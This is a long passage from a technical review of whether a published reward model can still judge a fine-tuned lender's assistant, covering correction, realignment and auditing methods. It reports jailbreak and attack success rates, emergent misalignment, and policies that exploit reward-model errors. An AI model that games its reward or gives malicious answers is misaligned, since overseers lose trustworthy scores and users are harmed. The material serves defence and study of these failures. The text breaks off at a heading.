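R2M adds an attention layer that mixes information from the hidden states into the representation the reward model scores. After each policy update, it takes a group of responses to the same prompt and treats the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. It uses these pairs to update only the attention layer and the final scoring layer. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores.

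Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Adding R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The win rate was only 25.4% when they replaced the hidden states with random noise, and 31.0% when they updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states, so the hidden states seem to contribute to the gain.

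It is less clear that they correct the reward model's mistakes. R2M's training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking, so they can reinforce its mistakes, as West-of-N's synthetic pairs can. Accuracy on labelled test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but those pairs came from the public UltraFeedback dataset, not from the trained policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on the reward model's error, but their proof relies on the doubtful assumption that the combined representation is already partly aligned with an ideal one.

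R2M would also make an auditor's job harder, because the same letter can get different scores depending on which policy's hidden states accompany it. A higher average score for the modified policy therefore wouldn't show that its letters were better.

### What the lender would have to share

The methods require different access to the modified policy, and most also need something from the developer.

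| Method | From whoever modified the policy | From the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM | The modified policy's probability for each old response | Old labelled pairs and the original policy's probabilities |
| RLP | Sampled responses | Old labelled pairs and the reward model |
| MetaRM | Sampled responses | Old labelled pairs |
| DIAL | Sampled responses | Old labelled pairs |
| R2M | Sampled responses and hidden states | The reward model |

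The requirements in the developer's column may be the bigger obstacle, since developers seldom release their comparison data. Only R2M works without that data. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies could use RLP, MetaRM or DIAL if the developer cooperated.

OCRM has an advantage for a lender with confidential files, because no applicant's data would leave the lender. The developer could send its old prompts and responses, without the labels, and the lender would return one probability for each response.

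These corrections don't give the reward model a new standard of quality, because the developer's labels contain no information about what the lender's lawyers want. This problem didn't arise in the OCRM experiments because they used the same gold reward model throughout. Lodkaew et al. (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, extend weighting for DPO to cases where the prompts, responses and preference labels all change, which is closer to the lender's situation.

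None of the five teams tested its method on a policy that someone else had fine-tuned. OCRM, RLP, MetaRM and R2M dealt with drift from the researchers' own reinforcement learning, and DIAL dealt with differences between datasets. R2M came closest, because its chat experiments used an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which wasn't built for the policies it scored. But those policies drifted in many small steps during the team's own training, rather than in one large change like the lender's.

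A lender that tries one of these methods will still need some labels to find out whether it worked. It could have people label new pairs of letters and compare the corrected and uncorrected reward models on them. If the two models disagree on 15% of pairs, about 460 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain in accuracy.

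## The case for restoring alignment from the original model

Retraining, reuse and correction are all ways to get a trustworthy score for the lender's outputs. But if the lender mainly wants to restore a behaviour that its fine-tuning removed, it may not need a score, because it still has the original policy, which behaves that way. Suppose the lender's assistant now answers harmful requests that the original policy refused. The old reward model may not penalise those answers, but the lender can run the original policy on any prompt, with very little compute, to see what it would have written instead.

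The original policy also provides a more detailed training signal than a reward model, because it gives a probability for every possible next token rather than one number for a whole response. Once a model matches the original policy, it can't improve any further at imitating it, whereas a model trained against a reward model can keep raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Going back to the original weights would discard what the lender's model learned from its loan files. Realignment methods therefore try to restore the old behaviour while keeping the new skill. Most of their tests measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully.

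### Distillation from two teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, use two teachers. The student starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. On harmful prompts it learns from the original model, and on task examples from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The loss at each token is

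$$\ell = \sum_{v \in K} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar q \log\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}$$

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, K is the set of the teacher's most probable tokens (50 in their ablation), and the barred terms are the total probability of all the others. If the original model begins a refusal with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the student does so 5% of the time, the loss is about 2.4, counting only that token and the remainder. On task examples the loss starts at zero, because the student and its teacher are identical.

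For their main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, mixing in 1,500 harmful examples. This raised its attack success rate from 1.7% to 62.1%. About 15 minutes of distillation on 1,500 examples reduced the rate to 2.4%, and the share of correct queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. In a similar run without the task teacher, the share of correct queries was 8 points lower.

The repair depends on the template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's own chat template with a minimal one, the repaired model's attack success rate rose back to 19.7%. The original model's rate under the minimal template was 18.6%, so the repaired model had mostly inherited this weakness, though Guo and colleagues describe it as a limit on realignment in general. The opposite mismatch does show a failure of the repair, because a model repaired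 under the minimal template still had a rate of 26.0% under the chat template, even with 6,500 examples. A lender should therefore run the repair with the template that its deployed assistant uses, then test it with others.

Despite the method's name, the published algorithm iterates over stored examples and never samples from the student, so the student isn't trained to recover from its own bad openings.

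### Adding a difference in weights

Another family of methods edits the weights directly. Someone takes an aligned model, fine-tunes a copy on harmful answers, and subtracts the copy's weights from the aligned model's. The difference, Δ, is a "safety vector" that can be added to other models with the same architecture. This would work perfectly if a model's outputs were a linear function of its weights:

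$$f(\theta + \Delta) = f(\theta) + \Delta \cdot \nabla f$$

If models were linear, ∇f would be the same everywhere, so adding Δ would have the same effect on the lender's model as on the original. Real models aren't linear, so Δ can have different effects on different models.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) refine this in two ways in *EnchTable*. They train the harmful copy on a linear approximation of the model, which should give a vector that combines better with other changes. They also scale the vector to a tenth of the size of the task's weight change, and shrink it further in layers where it overlaps with that change. They tested three models built on Llama 3 8B. The table compares simply adding a safety vector with the version of EnchTable that edits only feed-forward layers.

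| Model's speciality | Unsafe answers: fine-tuned | Plain addition | EnchTable | Task score: fine-tuned | Plain addition | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

Plain addition made the medical model less safe and less accurate, so the refinements matter a good deal. But EnchTable works better in some cases than others. On a Mistral model, it reduced unsafe answers only from 64.8% to 15.0%. The Llama-based code and maths models still gave unsafe answers to 25% to 45% of prompts that used misrepresentation to get around their safeguards.

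### Reusable adapters and selected neurons

A lender that updates its model every month would have to repeat the repair each time. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) try to make most of the work reusable. They weaken a copy of the aligned model, then train an adapter (a small set of additional weights) that makes the copy imitate the aligned model on harmful prompts. They keep the adapter only in the layers that respond most strongly to such prompts. For each new fine-tuned model, they attach the frozen adapter and use a few safety examples to learn only one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer.

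Across five model families and four tasks, the average attack success rate was 32.21% for the original models, 39.91% after fine-tuning and 28.44% with the adapter. The adapter more than reversed the increase from fine-tuning, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%. That average includes one unusual gain of 5.9 points, and the other 19 results fell by an average of about a quarter of a point. All four tasks were classification or yes-no questions, so they wouldn't reveal damage to a model's ability to write letters.

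In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the individual neurons involved in refusing. They train a simple classifier on each layer of the original model to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and select the neurons that contribute most to recognising harm. They then group neurons that respond alike, give each group one shared weight update, and freeze everything else. The same selection works for fine-tuned variants because their neurons are numbered as in the original, but each variant needs its own training on refusals and helpful answers.

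On ten models that other people had fine-tuned, NeST cut the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) from 53.8% to 0.8%. For one of them, the financial reasoning model Fin-R1, the rate fell from 72.2% to 0.2%. The original models averaged 44.5%, so NeST did much more than restore their old behaviour. It used the originals to identify where to train, and the new safety data accounted for the further improvement.

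The repair's effect on the downstream models' own skills is unclear. Behrouzi and colleagues tested general ability on the base models, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school maths, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on broad knowledge. They don't report how well Fin-R1 still reasons about finance. Repaired models refused only 0.9% of benign requests, but those requests came from the same dataset as the benign training examples. A loan applicant's question about whether the lender rejected her because of her age is a harder case.

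Developers can also realign a model while compressing it for deployment. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on the original model's internal activations to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. It then stores the fine-tuned model's weights at lower precision, choosing the rounding settings so that the classifiers again label harmful prompts as harmful. On Llama 2 models fine-tuned with up to 20% malicious data, the average harmfulness score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test went from 47.9% to 47.2%. Like an old reward model, the classifiers are stale, because they learned from one model's activations and then guide changes to another's. They seem to transfer well enough for the simple distinction between harmful and benign prompts.

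All these success rates also depend on a judge, usually another language model trained to recognise unsafe answers. In SafeGene's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge classified about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned models as successful. A second judge classified 80 of a sample of 2,400 responses, or about 3%, as successful attacks. The adapter helped by both judges' classifications, so the finding that it helps is more trustworthy than the size of the improvement. A lender that has set its reward model aside would still need an automatic judge to check whether the repair worked.

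### Reversing emergent misalignment

A small amount of good data is sometimes enough to restore alignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to undo it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

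Further training on secure code reduced the misaligned model's misalignment score on 44 test questions to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. The remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. GPT-4o, the original model, had written the correct answers in both datasets, so in effect its own outputs restored alignment.

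They attribute the speed to the bad data having amplified a character the model had already learned. They broke GPT-4o's activations down into features and found one that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. If fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing feature, a little good data could plausibly weaken it again.

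Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations also gave an early warning. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

The reversal wasn't complete. On a broader set of questions, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data seems to suppress the general misbehaviour but leave more of the narrow bad habit in place. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI caution that their result applies only to this kind of misalignment. If a lender's model has learned to give false reasons for refusing loans, fixing it would probably require letters that give the true reasons, and the original model can't write those without the facts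 of each case.

### The original model is also a reward model

Putting the reward model aside doesn't wholly avoid the problem of judging unfamiliar outputs. The formula for the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π_orig is the aligned original policy, π_SFT is the model it started from, and Z is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect rankings. Anyone with both models can therefore score any response by comparing its two probabilities. This score is an *implicit reward*, as opposed to the explicit reward that a separate reward model outputs. (Real training stops short of the optimum, so the match with R is only approximate.)

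Now suppose the lender wants to add the original's alignment to its own model. Training against the implicit reward, with the KL penalty measured from the lender's model, has the optimum

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{lender}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

This adds the change that alignment made in log-probabilities, instead of the change it made in weights. EnchTable would do roughly the same thing if models were linear, but with the harmful copy in place of the SFT model. Either way, the ratio has to score formal loan letters that neither of its two models learned to write.

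There is some evidence that implicit rewards handle such changes worse than explicit ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. Average accuracy after training on general chat data was:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
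|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

They attribute the first two rows to the implicit reward's reliance on exact words. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers those of its alternatives. Suppose a model completes "Your application was" with "declined" 50% of the time and "refused" 40%. Training on preferred letters that use "declined" raises its probability to 80% and lowers that of "refused" to 15%. With β = 1, the implicit reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for "declined" and log(0.15/0.4) = −0.98 for "refused", even though the two words mean the same thing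 here.

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. When they reworded the answers, explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. They also proved that, when responses are one word long and internal representations are fixed, an implicit reward model performs at chance on words it didn't see in training.

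Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. One experiment tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced one, so a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them.

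In the maths and code row, however, the implicit reward did better by 10 points. That advantage didn't reappear when the rewards were trained on maths and tested on chat and code, where both kinds were close to chance. The lender's letters combine new wording with a new subject, so these results don't show which kind of reward would judge them better. The results also come from implicit rewards trained directly on preference pairs, and the ratio between an RLHF policy and its SFT model may behave differently.

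This weakness may not matter much for restoring refusals. Refusing and complying are so different that even a crude signal can separate them, which is consistent with the large effects of the weight-editing methods. Distillation is even less exposed, because its target on harmful prompts is the original model's own answer. But sensitivity to wording would be a problem when distinguishing a good loan letter from a slightly worse one.

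### What the original model can't teach

The original policy never learned the lender's reason codes or its lawyers' preference for short letters. If it taught the student on loan applications, the student would drift back towards warm, conversational replies. The two-teacher method avoids this by using the fine-tuned model as the teacher on those prompts, but distillation then passes on that model's mistakes along with its skill, so the student would still write polished letters that give the wrong reason.

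Someone also has to decide which prompts count as harmful. This is easy for a request for help building a weapon, but much harder when the model could cause harm while doing its intended task. For the credit-risk assistant in *SafeTune*, a repair that restored the few points it had lost on general refusal tests would look like a success, even if its answers still discriminated. To fix the discrimination, the lender would have to write fair-lending prompts and check that the original model answers them well before using it as a teacher.

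These methods need the modified model's weights, so an auditor who can only send prompts can't apply them. The auditor can still use the original model as a baseline by sending both models the same harmful requests and comparing how often each refuses. Reinforcement learning with an existing reward model could also restore refusals, but it brings back the risk that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

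A lender that needs both repairs should probably restore refusals before paying for new labels on its letters. Realignment changes the model again, so labels collected beforehand would apply to letters from a model the lender no longer uses.

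## How much accuracy is lost on changed outputs, and whether the loss can be detected

Whether the lender needs new labels depends mainly on how well the old reward model still ranks the lender's letters. Advocates of retraining expect a much larger loss of accuracy than advocates of reuse do, and both can cite measurements. These measurements differ partly because they test different changes. Accuracy can drop because the responses or prompts are unfamiliar, because the annotators want something else, or because the responses in the new pairs are harder to tell apart.

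### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an open reward model from the Open Assistant project, whose training data included OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels because the better summary should still be better after translation.

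| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. One likely reason is that both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so much of an unfamiliar prompt's effect on their scores cancels out when the scores are compared.

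In a second test, they inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the prompts, the responses or both, at increasing rates. On lightly scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident just outside its training data. On heavily scrambled responses, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the untouched text. The translated responses behaved like lightly scrambled ones. A lender's letters could well behave the same way, in which case the reward model would make more mistakes and its confidence would give little sign of them.

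Translation is a poor imitation of fine-tuning, though, because it changes nearly every word while trying to keep the content, whereas fine-tuning on loan files changes the content of the letters. The test also used only one reward model, and machine translation errors may have made some labels wrong.

### Policies trained against a frozen reward model

Accuracy can fall much further when the policy has trained on the reward model's scores. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied this in *D2PO*, using four simple tasks with a formula for the true reward. In one, the policy writes a 50-word text and earns a point for each of 30 common words it includes. In another, it solves arithmetic expressions step by step and loses points for errors.

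They fitted a reward model to 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and used it to label pairs of new responses for training the policy with DPO. As training continued, they sampled pairs from the current policy and checked the reward model's rankings against the formula. Accuracy generally declined, most on word collecting and arithmetic, and at some points it was about 50%. The formula makes no labelling errors, so at those points the reward model was ranking pairs no better than chance.

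Part of such a decline could come from the pairs getting harder. But Singhal and colleagues also trained a second kind of reward model, which they regularly updated with new labels. Its accuracy did not fall and sometimes improved, while the initial reward model generally did worse on the same outputs. The updated model needed only 2,600 to 5,600 labels in total, depending on the task.

The policies in these tasks had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and counting words is an unusual goal for a chatbot. In a more realistic chat test, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and used a strong reward model called Eurus in place of people. Updating helped early in training, but less than in the simple tasks.

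The results apply most directly to a lender that trained against the published reward model. Even then, accuracy doesn't always collapse. Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen maths reward stayed accurate throughout training.

### Newer models answering the same questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, isolated the effect of new responses better than the other studies here. They sampled answers to olympiad-style maths problems from several older, weaker models (which solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt) and several newer, stronger ones (42% to 50%). They built one set of test pairs from each group, using the same problems for both. Each pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The answer key supplied the labels, so annotators' preferences could not differ between the sets.

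In one study, researchers fine-tuned three language models as judges on weaker models' answers, using three training methods. All nine resulting judges were less accurate on stronger models' answers. Some of that drop may reflect harder pairs, so a better measure is how much retraining helped on the same pairs. Retraining helped every judge, by up to 7.6 points for a 24-billion-parameter model and 4.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way. These points aren't directly comparable with ordinary accuracy, because a judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. Retraining also helped on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but somewhat less.

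The loss was smaller in the other direction: judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on the weaker models' answers. An old reward model may therefore stay more accurate after fine-tuning that makes a policy's answers worse in familiar ways than after fine-tuning that makes them better. But the lender's fine-tuning could also make its letters worse in unfamiliar ways.

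Nearly every judge was also less accurate on problems absent from its training data, even when the answers came from the same models. LeVine and colleagues found a much smaller effect from changing prompts, but they translated or scrambled existing prompts rather than asking new questions. A judge may have learned the answers to the maths problems it trained on, which wouldn't help it with new ones. The lender's applicants also ask new questions, and the right answers depend on their files.

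The loss also varies by subject, so the lender can't use a figure from someone else's test. Fiedler found that Mistral Large was much worse at judging one model's biology answers than another's. In the same comparison for maths, the gap between Mistral Large's pass rates for right and wrong answers was 0.52 for one model and 0.40 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Meta's monthly batches

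The closest evidence from a real product comes from Nie and colleagues at Meta, who tested each version of their reward model on four batches of preference pairs from late 2024. Each version trained on every batch up to its own date. These are the results on static chat data, for which annotators judged replies in finished conversations:

| Last batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
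|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each column of the table uses one set of pairs, so harder pairs can't explain the differences within it. On the December pairs, the three older reward models were 55.5% to 61.9% accurate, and the one trained on December data was 74.2% accurate. A reward model one batch out of date was 12 to 17 points less accurate than its successor. On interactive data, for which annotators themselves chatted with the characters, out-of-date reward models were 50.0% to 54.6% accurate.

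These are large losses for a month or so, but the changed policy may not explain all of them. The prompts changed as well, because each batch drew on recent conversations. The annotators' task also changed somewhat. The team kept its guidelines mostly consistent, but revised the annotators' questions in response to user feedback, newly observed failures and new features such as image generation. The replies also didn't all come from the newest policy. Some came from a pool of models, and others from prompts that experts had written to make a model revise a reply.

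In the table, the September reward model scored 57.2% on October's pairs, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's, so nearly all the loss came at the first step. If drift in the policy were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen with each new version, because policy changes accumulate. Accuracy depended on whether the reward model had trained on that particular batch, and hardly at all on how old it was.

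One possible explanation is that each batch has its own quirks, such as popular characters, recurring topics or its annotators' habits. If the training and test pairs from a batch share those quirks, the updated reward model's advantage comes partly from learning them. Nie and colleagues don't say in their account of this test how they separated the two sets. In their three-annotator experiment, training on pairs from the same dataset as the test pairs raised accuracy by only about 4 points, although that experiment may have used much less data.

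It seems less likely that the annotators' preferences reversed. If December's annotators had rewarded what September's had penalised, training on both batches should have lowered accuracy on September's pairs, but that accuracy rose slightly. This isn't conclusive, because a reward model could score conversations by different standards depending on which batch they resemble.

A very rough comparison with the other studies suggests that new responses account for about half of Meta's gap. LeVine and colleagues' reward model lost nearly 7 points when responses were translated, and Singh and colleagues' judges gained at most 7.6 from retraining on new responses, while Meta's gap averaged about 15. The tasks and measures differ too much to rely on this estimate. Meta could test it directly by having December's annotators relabel a few hundred September pairs, which would isolate the effect of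 the annotators. The same annotators could then judge pairs of replies that the December policy wrote to September's prompts, which would help separate the effect of the policy from that of the prompts.

The table gives the lender reason to be cautious about retraining as well as reuse. Each retrained reward model's accuracy fell to between 55.7% and 61.9% on the next batch. If the lender stopped changing its policy, it would remove one cause of that fall, but its applicants' questions will continue to change.

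### Signs that need no labels

It would be convenient to detect a loss of accuracy from the scores alone. LeVine and colleagues tried this with an *energy score*, a method from work on classifiers. For two responses with scores R₁ and R₂,

$$\text{energy} = -\log\left(e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}\right)$$

Low scores give high energy, which the method treats as a sign that a pair is unfamiliar. The reasoning comes from classification, where a familiar input normally gets a high score for at least one class.

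For translated responses, the energy score had an AUROC of about 73%. If one translated pair and one English pair are picked at random, the translated pair has the higher energy about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold that classifies 95% of one kind correctly misclassifies about 71% of the other, which is far too many mistakes for sorting individual letters.

Even a weak signal can be enough to detect that a whole batch has changed. At an AUROC of 73%, about 20 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the auditor already knows that the lender changed the model and needs to find out whether the reward model now ranks letters wrongly. Energy is a poor indicator of those ranking errors.

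Adding 2 to both scores lowers the energy by 2 without changing the ranking or the training loss. Worse, a response that the reward model overrates gets a high score and therefore looks familiar. In the three-type example, the polished letters with the wrong reason score highest and so have the lowest energy, even though the auditor most needs to find them.

*Score distributions* have similar problems. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking them after deployment, along with verifier disagreement and responses that score unusually high but have little independent support. This is a sensible way to catch problems, but many harmless changes can cause false alarms. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores. When they selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, hoping to find the hard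 ones, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations.

The spread of the scores can mislead the auditor. Dou and colleagues, who developed MetaRM, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) both treat small score differences between a shifted policy's responses as a sign that the reward model can no longer tell them apart. In the three-type example, however, the average difference between the scores of two random letters rises from 0.044 to 0.080 after fine-tuning, while accuracy on pairs of different types falls from 91% to 14%.

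*Ensemble disagreement* uses several reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) defines it as the standard deviation of their scores for one response:

$$U(x,y) = \mathrm{SD}\big(R_1(x,y), \ldots, R_K(x,y)\big)$$

The K reward models differ in their random seeds or in which part of the data they trained on. Training leads them to give similar scores to familiar responses, but nothing in the data makes them agree on unfamiliar ones, so their scores for those tend to differ more. The paper cites earlier work in which this disagreement was an effective way to find unfamiliar responses.

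Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that if every judge rewards the same irrelevant feature, they can agree confidently on the wrong ranking. Five reward models trained on conversations in which polished letters usually won would probably all prefer the polished letter with the false reason. The scores also need a common scale before they are compared, or the reward model with the widest range will dominate.

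An auditor who has one published reward model and none of its training data can't build such an ensemble. Comparing the model's scores with those of a few open reward models trained on other data is more practical, and probably better, since these models should share fewer errors. Meta's failed version 12 is an encouraging example, because the reward models fitted to user conversations and to internal conversations disagreed sharply about it. Sharp disagreement would be a good reason to buy labels, though its absence is only weak evidence that the old reward model still works.

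### How many labels an audit takes

The direct check is to have people label pairs of the lender's letters and count how many the reward model ranks correctly. The pairs must come from the modified policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading when a policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

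Suppose the reward model's accuracy was 72% on the developer's held-out pairs, and the auditor wants to know whether it has dropped to 65%, roughly the fall that LeVine and colleagues saw with translated responses. Write p₀ for the old accuracy and p₁ for the lower one. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With accuracies of 0.72 and 0.65, the top of the fraction is 1.14 and the bottom is 0.07, so n is about 265. The auditor would conclude that accuracy had fallen if the reward model ranked 178 or fewer of the 265 pairs correctly.

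The number depends heavily on the size of the drop:

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | A study with a similar result | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | LeVine and colleagues, translated prompts | 3,160 |
| 65% | LeVine and colleagues, translated responses | 265 |
| 57% | Nie and colleagues, out-of-date reward models | 60 |
| 50% | Singhal and colleagues, frozen reward model on some tasks | 28 |

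A lender can therefore find out in an afternoon whether its reward model has lost as much accuracy as Meta's did. Detecting a 2-point drop would take thousands of labels, which might be better used for retraining.

The calculation assumes that 72% is a fair standard for the new letters, which it may not be. The developer's pairs had different prompts and annotators, and they may have been easier. In a better audit, the auditor gives the same applicants' questions to the original and modified policies, then has the same people label pairs from each. Both accuracies are then estimates, so the auditor needs about 544 pairs per policy, or nearly 1,100 altogether. This design controls for the prompts and annotators, but it doesn't show whether one policy's pairs are harder to tell apart. To check that, the auditor would need to run a second reward model on the same pairs.

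Random sampling can also miss a serious failure in a small group of letters. If 2% of applicants ask whether the lender turned them down because of their age or sex, a sample of 265 pairs would contain about five of those cases. The reward model could get all five wrong without much effect on its overall accuracy. The auditor should sample such cases separately and report the reward model's accuracy on them as a separate figure.

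Using an AI judge for some of the labels would make the audit cheaper, but it assumes much of what the audit is meant to test. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge to compare two models. One of its tests assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also assumes the judge's error rates stay the same.

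### What label errors do to the result

People's labels are sometimes wrong, and this makes a drop harder to see. If a label is wrong with probability η, whether or not the reward model is right, then a reward model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

$$a' = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,a$$

Labeling errors multiply any difference in measured accuracy by 1 − 2η, where η is the error rate. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, η was about 16%, because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. A true drop from 72% to 65% would then be measured as 64.9% to 60.2%, and the auditor would need about 636 pairs to detect it instead of 265.

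Having three people label each pair and using the majority label would cut the error rate to about 7% and the number of pairs needed from 636 to about 375. But that would take 1,125 labels in total, so on this simple model it is more efficient to label 636 pairs once each.

A change in the rate of labeling errors is more dangerous than a high but constant rate, because it can look like a change in the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the developer's annotators were wrong 10% of the time and measured the reward model's accuracy at 72%, which implies a true accuracy of 77.5%. If the lender's staff are wrong 20% of the time, the measured accuracy on their labels will be 66.5%, even if the reward model ranks letters as well as before. The audit with 265 pairs would report a drop more often than not. To check for a change in the error rate, the auditor can have a second person label about a hundred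 pairs and compare the rate of agreement with the developer's, if it was published.

Independent label errors have a predictable effect on measured accuracy, but label errors raise it when annotators and the reward model make the same mistakes. If the lender's staff in the three-type example never opened the loan file and always chose the polished letter, the reward model's measured accuracy would be 100%, because it also always chooses that letter and ranks the other two types correctly. Its true accuracy is 14%. More of these labels would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. A few labels from people who check each letter against its file would be far more useful.

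### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measured one reward model's accuracy on policies that other people had fine-tuned. LeVine and colleagues translated or scrambled the text, Singhal and colleagues trained the policies themselves, Singh and colleagues switched to different models, and Meta changed several things at once.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would choose an open reward model whose original policy is also public, then download perhaps 20 versions of that policy that others have fine-tuned or merged. The set should include models with harmless changes of style, narrow business assistants, models that have lost their safety training, and a few trained against the reward model itself. Every model would answer the same prompts, plus some from its own field. The same annotators would compare pairs of responses from each model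 under one written standard, without knowing which model wrote them.

At 544 pairs each, the 20 modified policies and the original would require about 11,400 comparisons, around half as many as Anthropic's crowdworkers produced in their five weeks of online data collection. The researchers should also retrain the reward model for a few of the policies and test it on the same pairs, to learn how much of the lost accuracy retraining can recover. For the business assistants, a second set of labels from their owners would show how much of the loss comes from a change in what counts as good.

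The researchers could also use the same data to test the label-free signals properly. They would calculate the energy score, the spread of scores, ensemble disagreement and the KL divergence for each policy, then check which ones correlate with the loss of accuracy. With 20 policies, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.54, roughly the weakest that would be useful.

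If nearly every fine-tune lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, most people could reuse it for ranking without much worry. If accuracy fell by more than 10 points on ordinary business assistants, retraining would be the sensible default. If the losses varied widely and one of the signals predicted them, an owner could calculate that signal first and pay for labels only when it was high.

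## Whether a reward model that still ranks well can still train the modified policy

If the audit shows that the old reward model ranks the lender's letters as accurately as it ranked the original policy's replies, the lender can use it to pick the best of several drafts. Training the policy against it is less certain to work, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

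### Seventeen reward models and one policy

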